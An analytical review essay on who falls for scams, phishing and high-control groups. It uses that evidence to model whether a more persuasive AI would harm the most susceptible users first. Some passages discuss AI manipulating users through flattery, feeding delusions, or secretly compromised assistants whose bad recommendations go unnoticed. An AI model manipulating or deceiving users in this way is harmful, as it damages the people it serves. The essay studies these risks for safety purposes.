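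The story also has to fit what the person expects. Someone who has ordered nothing can easily dismiss a false parcel notice, but someone waiting for a parcel may not question it. A scammer who sends the same notice to thousands of people doesn't need to know who is expecting a parcel, because some of them will be. A poor fit can give the scam away. One participant in *Engineered Persuasion* became mildly suspicious of a supposed staff survey because the reward it offered seemed too promotional for a real survey.

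### Fifteen months of fake phishing emails

The best way to separate the person from the moment is to test the same people repeatedly, without telling them when. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, did this at a large company whose businesses included logistics, finance and transport. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The emails asked them, for example, to check their password or open a delivery note. The researchers counted an employee as fooled only if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website.

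Employees fell for 4.1% of the emails. Over the 15 months, 25.4% of employees fell for at least one, but only 6.1% fell for two or more, including one person who fell for six of the eight.

Employees aged 18 and 19 were fooled most often, and shop staff who used a single specialised program all day were fooled more often than office workers. Gender made no difference once the researchers accounted for people's jobs.

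The company randomly assigned a third of the employees to see no warning above the email, a third to see a short warning that it looked suspicious, and a third to see a warning that listed reasons. The group with no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for the short warning and 893 for the detailed one. Similar groups of people therefore took about three times as many dangerous actions when nothing prompted them to be careful.

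The number of repeat victims is a rough measure of how much people differed in susceptibility. If every employee had the same 4.1% chance of falling for each email, we would expect 28.7% to fall at least once and 4.1% to fall more than once. In fact, 6.1% fell more than once, about one and a half times as many. But the warnings explain some of that excess, because employees who happened to see none were at higher risk with every email. Allowing for this, we would expect about 5% to be repeat victims if all employees were equally susceptible.

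Training may also explain some of it. The company showed half of the employees a page of advice whenever they fell for an email, and that half took more dangerous actions than the other half (2,730 against 2,155). In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. The emails also varied in difficulty, which would reduce the number of repeat victims expected by chance and so slightly strengthens the evidence that the employees themselves differed. Overall, they probably differed in susceptibility, but not by much.

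The experiment can't rule out a very small group of extremely susceptible people. If one person in 100,000 were like that, a sample of 14,733 would probably not contain any.

Employees were also good at reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using the company's report button throughout the study. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people in a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely come within five minutes. During the last five months, employees reported real phishing 918 times. By searching for similar emails, the researchers traced these reports to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Only 68% of all reports were correct, but an automatic filter dealt with most of the mistakes, leaving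 the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

Very few of these reports came from victims; most came from people who had seen through the attacks. Among employees who fell for a fake email and did not see the training page, only 6% reported it straight away. This kind of warning differs from a count of people harmed. It also depends on many people receiving much the same message, whereas a chatbot can say something different to each user.

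### What repeated attempts do

Lain and colleagues conclude that many employees will eventually fall for phishing if the emails keep coming. This can happen even when each email is unlikely to succeed. If a person has a 2% chance of falling for each email, and the attempts are independent, their chance of resisting 50 of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. About 64% of such people would therefore fall for at least one.

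This assumes that everyone has the same 2% risk per attempt. At the other extreme, 2% of people might fall for every attempt and the rest for none, so the total would still be 2% after 50 attempts. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. The table adds an invented mixed population in which one person in ten has an 11% risk per attempt and everyone else has a 1% risk, which keeps the average at 2%.

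| Attempts per person | Share who have fallen, if everyone has a 2% risk | Share who have fallen, in the mixed population | High-risk people as a share of victims in the mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 44% |
| 50 | 64% | 46% | 22% |

In the mixed population, the most susceptible people tend to be deceived first. They make up more than half of the victims after one attempt but less than a quarter after 50, even though the scam has not become more persuasive. A growing share of ordinary people among the victims could therefore just mean that everyone has had more exposure.

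Real attempts are not independent. Someone who has just lost money may be warier for a while, and a scammer who calls five times in one week reaches the person in the same bad week each time. Both effects would lower the 64%. Attempts that wear a person down, as the callers wore down Cowles, would raise it.

### Why some scammers send implausible messages

Some scammers send emails that almost nobody could believe, which seems odd if nearly anyone can be caught at the right moment. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) offers an economic explanation. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and a further 34% named another West African country. Many people now associate Nigeria with scams, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would name almost anywhere else.

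Herley argues that scammers want fewer, more promising replies. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long correspondence that takes up somebody's time. The worst outcome for the scammer is a person who writes back for weeks, then asks a relative for advice and backs out. A ridiculous opening discourages such people from replying at all, so those who do reply are more likely to go through with it.

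The model itself is short. Let C be the cost of pursuing one person who never pays, G the net gain from one who does, and d the fraction of people who would pay if pursued. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who pursues everyone profits only if each success brings in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue, and be more selective as potential victims become rarer.

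In Herley's example, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who will pay. If 10% of people would pay, the most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of them, along with some people who won't. If only 1% would pay, the most profitable strategy is to pursue just 34% of them. A tenfold fall in potential victims therefore causes a 24-fold fall in actual victims. The scammer drops many people who would have paid, because finding them would mean wasting too much time on people who won't.

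Herley theorized about what would be profitable but did not test the theory by comparing crude emails with polished ones. Levy accepts that implausibility can work as a filter, but thinks there are far too few very credulous people to support the world's scammers.

AI lowers the cost of conversation. Suppose a scammer makes $2,000 from each success and spends $20 of labour on each failed pursuit. Pursuing a group of people is then profitable only if more than about one in 100 of them would send money. If a chatbot can hold the same conversation for two cents, the threshold drops to about one in 100,000. The scammer can then profit from talking to people who will argue, ask for proof and nearly always withdraw. The scammer would also do better to replace the ridiculous opening with a plausible one that draws in as many people as possible.

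Some costs would remain. Herley points out that scammers must recruit "mules", people who move stolen money, to empty bank accounts. But scammers mostly pay mules after a success, so these payments reduce the gain from each victim without making it more expensive to target someone who may not fall for the scam.

If scams have mostly caught the gullible, that may be partly because talking to everyone else was too expensive. By lowering that expense, AI could widen the range of victims without being more persuasive than a human scammer.

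### Paying without fully believing

Both Eve and Cowles had doubts. Cowles told the man on the phone that she didn't believe he was from the CIA, but then paid him. Levy thinks cases like these show that a scammer doesn't always have to convince the victim.

Levy's argument starts from evidence that people are good at rejecting implausible claims when something is at stake. Millions of Americans said they believed that senior Democrats were running a paedophile ring from a Washington pizza restaurant, but only two or three acted on it. Levy infers that most of the others didn't really believe it. Yet victims of romance fraud hand over thousands of pounds in response to equally unlikely stories. Either these victims are much more credulous than other people, or they can act on a story without believing it.

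Levy proposes that many of them are betting. People buy lottery tickets knowing they will probably lose, because the prize is attractive and winning is at least possible. Few people would spend thousands of pounds on a lottery ticket, though, so Levy also points to a difference between the two bets. A gambler bets on something that hasn't happened yet, while Eve was betting partly on something that was already true or false, whether Michael was a soldier who loved her. As long as she wasn't certain, she could enjoy imagining that he was. On this view, each payment gave her something straight away, because it helped keep that possibility open.

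Levy argues against the explanation that Eve only half-believed Michael and wanted his story to be true, because people act on what they think most likely when the stakes are high. He also doubts that a momentary lapse could explain it, since a romance scam lasts for weeks and the victim has time to rest and reconsider each night. Cowles had no pleasant fantasy to protect, but Levy allows that lapses probably played a large part in what she did, because she had no chance to rest.

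The reply still has some force. People buy insurance against fires they don't expect, so acting on an unlikely possibility isn't unusual in itself. Victims may also remember having more doubts than they had at the time, because people don't like to admit they were completely fooled. Levy suggests an experiment that would help, in which a partner known to lie a certain amount of the time tells gamblers that the money is already theirs. If Levy is right, the gamblers will stake more on the partner's word than on the turn of a card with the same odds.

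Some experimental evidence suggests that people's actions can change without a change in their beliefs. In the study by Kircanski and colleagues, emotion made people more willing to buy the advertised products but didn't make them believe the advertisements any more. A persuasion test that measures only belief could therefore miss changes in what people are willing to do.

### A kind of person, or a state?

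Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, come closest to measuring this. They analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. The gap could exist because some people are always more likely to click, or because clicking once and then seeing the training page makes a person more likely to click again.

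After adjusting for differences between the emails, the gap was 11.6 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the earlier click itself caused 1.4 to 7.1 of those points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are, which is true at the lower end of that range but not the upper. "Who they are" also includes the jobs they do, since someone who opens invoices all day has more chances to make a mistake.

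Lasting differences between people are therefore real, but they don't divide people neatly into two kinds. Even those who had just clicked ignored the next email 80% of the time. On these figures, roughly three-quarters of the clicks on each email came from people who had not clicked on the one before. The type of approach also mattered, since an earlier click raised the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points when the two emails used entirely different tactics and by 11.1 points when they used the same ones.

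Some approaches fool nearly everyone. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts sometimes did worse than other people, apparently because they focused on how the assistant worked and less on what it told them. Failing to notice a bad recommendation is much less serious than losing one's savings, but these people, much like most chatbot users, had asked the assistant for help and had little reason to be on guard against it.

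Susceptibility is most clearly a lasting trait when its cause is something like early dementia. For most other people it is a state they enter more or less often, depending on their temperament, their job and what is going on in their lives. Almost anyone could probably enter it, given enough attempts or one at a bad enough time. This makes it hard to predict who the first victims of a more persuasive AI would be. It also means we might learn more about everybody else from those victims than we would if they belonged to a separate, fragile minority. But nearly all of this evidence concerns clicking on links and sending money, and the effect of a chatbot that feeds someone's delusions may depend much more on who that person is.

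## Who joins high-control groups, and why do most who are approached stay out?

A scammer usually wants money, but a high-control group, often called a cult, demands strong commitment and regulates its members' friendships, information and daily life. The best-known case is Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in November 1978, most of them from cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, recalls that people asked afterwards why adults, some of them reasonably well educated, would kill themselves on the orders of a man who seemed mad to outsiders.

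Recruitment figures show that most people who meet high-control groups don't join. These figures are the simplest check on the belief, which many people came to hold, that such groups must use some kind of mind control. If the groups did, a skilled enough one could recruit almost anyone, and its first recruits would be a warning to everybody else.

### How many people join?

The best figures come from the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies after its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s it invited potential recruits to short residential workshops. According to The Spectator (1984), the hosts never left guests alone and complimented them constantly. In Liverpool, someone told the sociologist Eileen Barker, who was there for research, that she had a beautiful nose.

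For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker recorded what happened to about 1,000 people who went to workshops in 1979. About 90% did not join. Between 8% and 10% joined for more than a week, and about 4% were full-time members two years later, so at least half of those who joined had left by then.

Many people who had some contact with the church never attended a workshop. Fewer than one in 200 visitors to a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later, according to a passage reproduced in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*. That figure is less reliable, because the passage's numbers for workshop guests don't quite match the others. But the movement certainly stayed small. Barker estimates it never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at once, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s.

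Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain membership when nine out of ten guests went home. Critics replied that 4% is a remarkable result for one weekend. At the rallies of the evangelist Billy Graham, only about 1% of the audience came forward, and those people then went back to their families and jobs. But workshop guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church, so they were probably more interested than the average person in a stadium. The figures rule out a method that works on nearly everybody, but not one that works very well on a few people.

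### Seven conditions for conversion

The best-known account of how people join is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), an observational study of the same church's first American branch when it had 21 converts. The paper disguises the names, and complete information was available for 15 of the converts. It proposes seven conditions for conversion, with fewer people remaining available at each step.

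1. The person feels acute frustration over a long period. Elmer, a factory worker who saw himself as an inventor and a man of learning, had failed at college twice.
2. They look for a religious answer to their problems, rather than a psychiatric or political one. A former soldier kept moving between the group's house and a psychiatric ward because he couldn't decide which kind of help he needed.
3. They have given up on ordinary churches and think of themselves as searching for something better.
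4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town, a lost job or the end of their studies.
5. They become attached to a member. Lester, a graduate student, put his life in the hands of the group's missionary, "Miss Lee", weeks before he could reconcile her doctrine with his intellect.
6. Nobody outside the group has a strong enough hold on them to stop it. One newly married student, whose wife could not accept the group, ran into a prayer meeting in tears to say that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true.
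7. They spend time with committed members every day. Several of the earliest converts said they believed but did little about it for months, until Miss Lee moved into a house that two of them owned.

On this account, the first six conditions lead someone to say they believe, and the seventh leads them to work for the group full time.

The model fits all 15 cases, but Lofland and Stark built it from those cases, so the fit does not test the model. They also concede that many people who never join a cult live with worse frustrations. They thought the group had few, if any, advantages over other unusual religions in attracting people with these problems, and was simply the one those people encountered. If another group had reached Elmer first, he might have joined that one.

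*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested the conditions on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members chant daily. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half. He and Phillips also randomly sampled 504 members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail to check several of the conditions.

Only 22% of these converts had been looking for a religious answer before they joined. About 72% mentioned a possible turning point, such as losing a job, getting divorced or leaving school. Most kept their ties to friends and relatives outside the group, and some of those relationships improved. Snow and Phillips concluded that two of the seven conditions, attachment to a member and intensive contact with the group, were essential. In *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, Greil and Rudy compared the model with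 ten case studies of conversion and singled out the same two conditions.

Nichiren Shoshu members lived in their own homes and kept their jobs, so the movement controlled much less of their lives than the Unification Church did. It is probably better evidence of how people adopt new beliefs than of how they come to give up everything else.

### Friends and relatives

Of the 330 converts, 58% joined through a friend and another 24% through a relative. Miss Lee's first converts were also connected through personal ties. She befriended a housewife named Bertha, who had two friends among her neighbours. One of them was married to Merwin, who worked with Elmer.

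In *Networks and Religion*, Everton calls recruitment through personal ties about as close to a law as the social sciences get. He cites Marc Sageman's study of violent jihadists, in which 83% had joined through some sort of social tie. There are exceptions, such as the Hare Krishna movement, which had to recruit strangers because it required members to cut their outside ties.

These percentages don't show how effective friendship is in recruiting, because members may approach their friends more often than they approach strangers. To measure that, we also need the number of people who said no. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) reports conversion rates that include refusals, using records from the Mormon church, which recruits on a huge scale but is not a high-control group in the sense used here. About one in 1,000 cold calls by missionaries led to a conversion, compared with half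 of the meetings arranged in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

The 500-fold gap in conversion rates overstates how much easier friendship makes conversion. Stark points out that missionaries often arrive only after friends or relatives have made someone seriously interested, and those who aren't interested never come to the meeting. Still, the gap suggests that most of the persuasion happens over months of ordinary friendship, before any missionary speaks.

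Stark argues that people convert when their ties to members outweigh their ties to everyone else. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* describes two rival views, one in which people join because they have a network of friends and one in which they join because they lack one. Stark's explanation helps reconcile them, since the effect of friends probably depends on whether they belong to the group. A man whose only close friend is a member may be easier to recruit than either a man with 20 friends outside the group or a man with no friends at all. Snow and Phillips add that the type of group matters. A commune that asks people to leave home has to overcome their relatives' objections, while a movement that lets them stay at home can recruit the relatives too.

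A person's susceptibility can rise sharply in the week a close friend joins, and so can their exposure, because the friend now has a reason to keep inviting them. A cluster of recruits in one town may therefore reflect who knew whom, and provide very little evidence about whether those people were unusually easy to persuade.

### The brainwashing dispute

Theories of brainwashing give much less weight to friendship and much more to technique. Most derive from *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's study of people the Chinese Communists had put through political re-education. Lifton described an environment that controls what people hear, pushes them to confess, supplies stock phrases that cut arguments short, and treats the doctrine as more reliable than their own experience.

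The psychologist Margaret Singer applied similar ideas to cults. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, which she wrote with the sociologist Richard Ofshe, describes programmes that first change how a person sees the world and then make them conform. The person accepts the new outlook, other members watch them and report back to the organisation, and the organisation punishes or rewards them accordingly. Together, these produce a "highly deployable agent".

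Lofland and Stark use nearly the same phrase for a full convert, and the daily contact with committed members that they describe sounds fairly similar to Singer's peer monitoring. Barker mentions that the sociologists Long and Hadden asked whether the two models really contradict each other. The models disagree mainly about how much the recruit chooses. Lofland and Stark's converts go along with their friends, whereas in the brainwashing account recruits can't resist what is done to them.

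In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day Unification workshop in northern California under an assumed identity. She expected to see brainwashing and didn't, but she was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her. Because this was one visit by a researcher who knew what to look for, we can't infer from it how the same weekend affected a less informed 20-year-old.

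The church also deceived many people about what they were attending. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter judged from conversations with members around the United States that deception brought in about half of new recruits in the early 1970s. That is manipulation under the definitions used here, even if the guests were free to leave. The deception also makes the 90% who went home harder to interpret, since some may have left as soon as they found out who their hosts were.

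#### The American Psychological Association's decision

In the 1980s, Singer chaired an American Psychological Association (APA) task force on "deceptive and indirect" methods of persuasion and control. *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) covered cults and "large group awareness trainings", which are intensive commercial self-improvement courses. People often call it the DIMPAC report, after the task force's initials.

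In its *Memorandum* (1987), the responsible board of the American Psychological Association rejected the report, writing that it lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach. Two outside reviewers had been harsher. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa, who had no sympathy for Moon, called brainwashing a sensationalist idea that explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut objected that the report gave no data to support its statement that a significant percentage of cult members were clearly harmed.

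In the same memorandum, the board said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, though opponents of the brainwashing theory have treated the memorandum as a verdict on the theory. Fisher also complained that good data did not exist, and that lack of data weakens confident denials of harm as much as confident claims of it.

It is also unclear whether the report was finished. In the American Psychological Association's *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (1986), an official was still asking for a clean final version with a complete reference list. The board regarded the version it received as the final draft without its references. Missing references might excuse a few unsupported statements, but Fisher objected mainly to the report's reasoning and the quality of the research behind it. Singer and Ofshe later sued the association.

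Defenders of the brainwashing theory can best answer its critics by dropping the claim that brainwashing explains why people join. The sociologist Stephen Kent has described it as a way to keep members rather than recruit them. On that view, the 90% of workshop guests who went home aren't evidence against brainwashing, because nobody had yet had the chance to control them. Jonestown fits this view well. Jones's followers had rehearsed the suicide several times in an isolated settlement, and several people were shot as they tried to escape.

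The Unification Church fits it less well, since most of its members left within a few years. Ordinary affection can also keep people in a group for years without any special technique, because leaving would mean losing a sister, for example. Everton reports figures from Stark and Bainbridge on a group that expected the world to end soon. Only 14% of the leaders' close relatives left, compared with 25% of those related to the leaders' relatives, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group.

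### Evidence from former members

Barker also objects that supporters of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members. They relied on former members, particularly those who had been through "deprogramming", in which relatives or hired strangers seized a member and held them until they renounced the group. Several studies found that deprogrammed members condemned their old group much more strongly than those who had left on their own. Deprogramming may have taught them to see themselves as victims, or their families may have intervened in the worst cases.

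Clinics have a similar problem. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 former members have lasting psychological trouble. Half of those 100 see a therapist who specialises in cults, as do ten of the other 900. An accurate report on the therapist's patients would find lasting trouble in 50 out of 60, or 83%, when the rate among all former members is 10%. The patients would also be a poor guide to what sort of person joins, because people who were already fragile may be the most likely to need help afterwards.

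Surveys of former members often draw heavily on a few groups. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's survey covered 48 groups, but 44% of respondents had belonged to the Unification Church. Respondents' average age on joining was 21, compared with 24.8 in a later survey that drew on a wider range of groups. Some common beliefs about cult recruits may therefore describe recruits to the Unification Church, which concentrated on university students.

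Studies of current members are biased in the other direction. Nichiren Shoshu's newspaper printed testimonies partly to attract recruits and had no reason to print the story of someone who had joined, suffered and left. Some sociologists also attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, a practice that Barker defended and other scholars attacked. This is less of a concern for her workshop figures than for most, because they are counts of who stayed and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the church.

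### Which people are most likely to join?

Researchers have suggested many reasons for joining, but these also apply to many people who never join. Barker describes a report that listed nine, including a search for family, rebellion, idealism, a wish for adventure and a dead-end job. She remarks that anyone who read such explanations might wonder why all young adults had not joined. Very few of the studies compared members with similar people who had stayed out, but Barker's did. According to BRIN, a catalogue of surveys on religion in Britain, she collected information on 224 British members, 217 people who attended a workshop and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

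**Recent life changes.** A recent major life change is probably the most believable predictor of joining. It frees up time and loosens obligations, and scams also seem to work better when people are going through a bad time. Among Nichiren Shoshu converts, 72% reported such a change, but they had joined between 1960 and 1974, and the list of changes included military service and dropping out of school. Many young Americans of the time could have reported at least one of these, so the size of the effect is unknown.

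**Distress.** The Nichiren Shoshu testimonies mention an average of 3.1 personal problems each, and 69% mention a "spiritual" problem such as a lack of purpose. But personal problems were also common among American adults in general. In a 1957 national survey, 19% said they had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown, and about 41% reported problems in their marriage.

Converts' memories of their earlier lives may also be unreliable. One convert recalled thinking he was "pretty cool" until chanting showed him he had been "a total loser". Snow and Phillips argue that conversion teaches people to see their earlier lives as unhappy. If so, asking members how they felt before they joined would make distress look like a cause of joining even if it played no part.

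**Loneliness and weak outside ties.** Some of Lofland and Stark's converts knew almost nobody nearby. Most had acquaintances, but none close enough to notice what was happening or feel entitled to interfere. Having weak ties is a little different from feeling lonely, which seems to raise the risk of being defrauded mainly among depressed older people. One convert, Lester, knew many people through campus religious groups and may not have felt alone, but none of them was in a position to talk him out of joining. Weak ties are a plausible factor in joining communes, but the evidence comes from very few people, and the Buddhist converts show that they are not necessary for every conversion.

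Estimates of how many converts were already religious seekers vary widely. Snow and Phillips classed 22% of their converts as seekers. Marcia Rudin, writing in a law journal about people who "shop around" among cults, cites Galanter's finding that 90% of the Unification Church members he studied had some previous involvement. The studies covered different groups, and some previous involvement is a much weaker test than years spent looking for the truth. Seeking probably helps explain which people accept an invitation to a religious weekend, but it can't be a requirement.

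Education does not appear to protect people from joining. Barker says most members of these movements were middle class, and that Jones's group was unusual in recruiting many disadvantaged people. In the later survey of former members, 43% had been students when they joined. This may not mean that students are more susceptible than other people their age, because recruiters went to universities to look for them.

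**Mental illness.** Psychological tests comparing members with the general population, including several by Galanter, found little sign that members were abnormal. The clinical psychologist Stephen Ash disagreed, arguing that cults cause a recognisable disorder. Both claims could be partly true, since people might be healthy when they join and ill when they leave.

The founding members of the group Lofland and Stark studied look different, because Miss Lee, Bertha and Lester had all had visions or similar experiences before they joined. They were three people out of a very small circle, and the first people to join an unknown sect are probably odder than those who join once it has houses and several hundred members. If that is true of other groups, the earliest recruits would be a poor guide to the later ones.

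None of these predictors comes close to identifying who will join. Research on scam victims has the same limitation, but research on high-control groups has the further weakness that hardly anyone measured recruits before they met the group.

### How joining differs from being scammed

Joining usually takes much longer than paying a scammer. Most of Lofland and Stark's converts needed weeks or months to go from saying they believed to working for the group. One convert's older sister gave up her flat and moved in after about 11 months of pressure. A recruit therefore has many chances to stop, while a person entering a password on a fake website has only one. Most recruits take one of those chances, which is a large part of why so few become members.

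Recruits also get something real from the group. The people who welcomed Lester seem to have been fond of him, whereas the soldier Eve fell in love with was invented by romance fraudsters. Miss Lee compared her own conversion to leaving a stuffy room for fresh air. Someone in that position has no moment of discovery like the one when the gold fails to arrive, and may not feel harmed while they remain a member, so a count of complaints would miss them.

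Over time the group replaces the people who might have objected. In a commune, the recruit eats, works and prays with people who share the new beliefs, so leaving can mean losing one's home, job and friends at once. A scammer also tries to keep victims from talking to their families, but has to do it by telephone and usually can't keep it up for long.

Members then recruit others, which scam victims rarely do. The number of recruits can therefore grow even if the group gets no better at persuasion, as long as each new member brings new friends to recruit. Growth can also stall when the group is as persuasive as before. Stark argues that movements stop growing when members no longer have outside friends to convert.

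The history of the Unification Church doesn't support the idea that harm to a susceptible few comes before harm to people in general. Lofland watched the church for more than a decade and saw its recruiting become more systematic. The church grew from a few dozen American members to several thousand, then stopped growing. Barker found no sign in 1986 that such movements were still expanding, and membership had levelled off or fallen since Jonestown. Better methods brought in more of roughly the same kind of people, mostly young and with little to occupy them, but never the typical adult.

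The fact that most people stayed out could mean that the typical adult couldn't be persuaded, or only that persuading them took too much effort. A workshop needed enough hosts to stay with each guest for a whole weekend, and nine in ten guests then went home.

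## Why might a more persuasive AI harm the most susceptible first?

Most guests at the Unification Church's workshops left without joining, and most employees ignored most of the fake phishing emails. We can't tell from these results how much more persuasion it would have taken to sway them. A simple statistical model lets us put numbers on that question and see what could stop harm to a few people from being a warning to everyone else.

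Suppose people's resistance to persuasion follows a bell curve, roughly as height does, so that most people are close to the average and very few are far from it. Suppose also that an AI puts the same persuasive pressure on everyone who uses it, and that a person is harmed when the pressure exceeds their resistance. If the AI grows steadily more persuasive, it will harm the people with the least resistance first and the typical person much later.

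Let t be the gap between the pressure and the median person's resistance, in standard deviations. Then

share harmed = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(t) is the part of the bell curve that lies below t. When t is zero, the AI harms half of its users.

Geneticists use the same mathematics for disease. *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits* describes a model in which a person's liability to an illness depends on their genes, their environment and chance, and they fall ill if it passes a fixed threshold. A worse environment raises everybody's liability, much as a more persuasive AI would raise the pressure on everybody. In the similar stress-vulnerability model of psychosis, described in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”*, illness begins when outside stress is too much for a person with an existing vulnerability. These precedents make the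 threshold model a reasonable starting point, but they don't show that resistance to AI persuasion follows a bell curve. The numbers below are illustrative.

### A sevenfold rise that the typical person doesn't notice

The table shows how many people are harmed as the gap closes. It also includes a hypothetical group of users whose average resistance is one standard deviation lower than other people's.

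| Gap to the median person (standard deviations) | Harmed per 100,000 | Harmed per 100,000 in the less resistant group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 135 | 43 |
| 3.5 | 23 | 621 | 27 |
| 3 | 135 | 2,275 | 17 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 15,866 | 7 |
| 1 | 15,866 | 50,000 | 3 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 84,134 | 1.7 |

When the gap between the median person and harm falls from 4 standard deviations to 3.5, the number of people harmed rises from about 3 to 23 in 100,000, roughly sevenfold. The median person is still far from harm and has no reason to notice a change. A further fall to 3 multiplies the number harmed by a little under six. Small gains in persuasiveness therefore produce large percentage rises in harm while harm is rare, which is the main argument for watching the most susceptible users.

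*Canalization* notes that under a threshold model, a risk factor's odds ratio depends on how common the disease is, and that genetic effects should look smaller where the disease is more common. In the last column, the less resistant group has 43 times the risk of other people at a gap of 4, but only seven times their risk at a gap of 2. If that group were a tenth of all users, it would make up about 83% of the victims at a gap of 4, 65% at a gap of 3 and 44% at a gap of 2. So if the model is right, ordinary people should make up a growing share of the victims as AI becomes more persuasive. Longer exposure can produce the same change, as in the example of repeated scam attempts.

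### How long would the warning last?

The most susceptible 1 in 10,000 people are about 3.7 standard deviations from the median. Dividing that distance by the speed at which AI gains persuasive power gives the lead time between harm to those people and harm to the typical person. The table also shows the lead time before an AI could harm one person in ten, because that would already be a disaster.

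| Gain per year (standard deviations) | From 1 in 10,000 to one in ten | From 1 in 10,000 to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 4 | 7 months | 11 months |

These speeds are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. Any delay in noticing the harm also shortens the warning time. If researchers need a year to collect and check their data, they lose about a quarter of the warning time when AI gains one standard deviation a year, and all of it when AI gains four.

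The definition of harm has a fairly small effect on when harm would be expected to appear. Astral Codex Ten estimates one case of AI psychosis per 100,000 people a year under a strict definition, and a loose one gives about 1 in 10,000. If these rates are treated as shares of users, the tenfold difference between them is only about half a standard deviation on the susceptibility curve. If AI persuasiveness rose by one standard deviation a year, switching definitions would shift the expected timing by about six months.

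People's resistance must also depend on what the AI wants from them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Among those who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of human persuaders. Some of them may have moved only slightly, and none did anything ruinous. Still, AI can already change the policy opinions of people close to the median in susceptibility. Even if AI persuasion ruins few people, then, it doesn't follow that everyone else is unaffected.

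### One person's weakness may not be another's

The model gives each person a single level of resistance. Scam victims don't fit this very well, since the people who lose money to fake technical support are often not the people who lose it to fake investments.

Suppose flattery harms lonely users, while an official is more likely to give way to a well-documented argument. If susceptibility to flattery and susceptibility to argument have a correlation of 0.3, someone four standard deviations more susceptible than average to flattery would be, on average, 1.2 standard deviations more susceptible to argument. If the correlation is zero, they would be no more susceptible to argument than anyone else, and we could infer nothing about the official from their case.

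People can also be vulnerable because they are busy rather than lonely. In the experiment with a secretly compromised AI assistant, Li and colleagues found that people became absorbed in their main task, or checked the first few things the assistant did and then stopped checking.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded affected AI's lead over human persuaders. Only people's existing opinion of the policy and their knowledge of the issue clearly did. Both concern the topic of the conversation, which is roughly what we would expect if no one were especially susceptible to AI across topics. However, a trait that made people easier for both humans and AI to persuade would leave AI's lead unchanged, so the study could have missed such a trait.

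There could still be a warning even if susceptibilities to different kinds of appeal were uncorrelated. Each kind would have its own most susceptible people, and an AI that improved at every kind would harm some people in each group. But if companies made chatbots less flattering while the chatbots' arguments kept improving, the number of delusional users could fall as the risk to officials rose.

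A versatile AI would also give less warning. Suppose an AI could try ten kinds of appeal in turn until one worked, and people's resistance to each was uncorrelated with their resistance to the others. To harm half of all people, it would need each appeal to work on only 6.7% of them. Going from harming 1 in 10,000 people to harming half would then take a gain in persuasiveness of about 2.8 standard deviations, rather than 3.7. If persuasiveness rose by one standard deviation a year, that would mean almost a year less warning.

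### What if weak systems already harm the most susceptible?

A warning based on the most susceptible users works only if stronger AI harms people whom weaker AI did not. If even a crude program is enough to harm them, the number harmed will reach its maximum early and be of little use for judging later systems. ELIZA, the therapist program from the 1960s, is the obvious test case because few programs could be weaker. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" without understanding either sentence.

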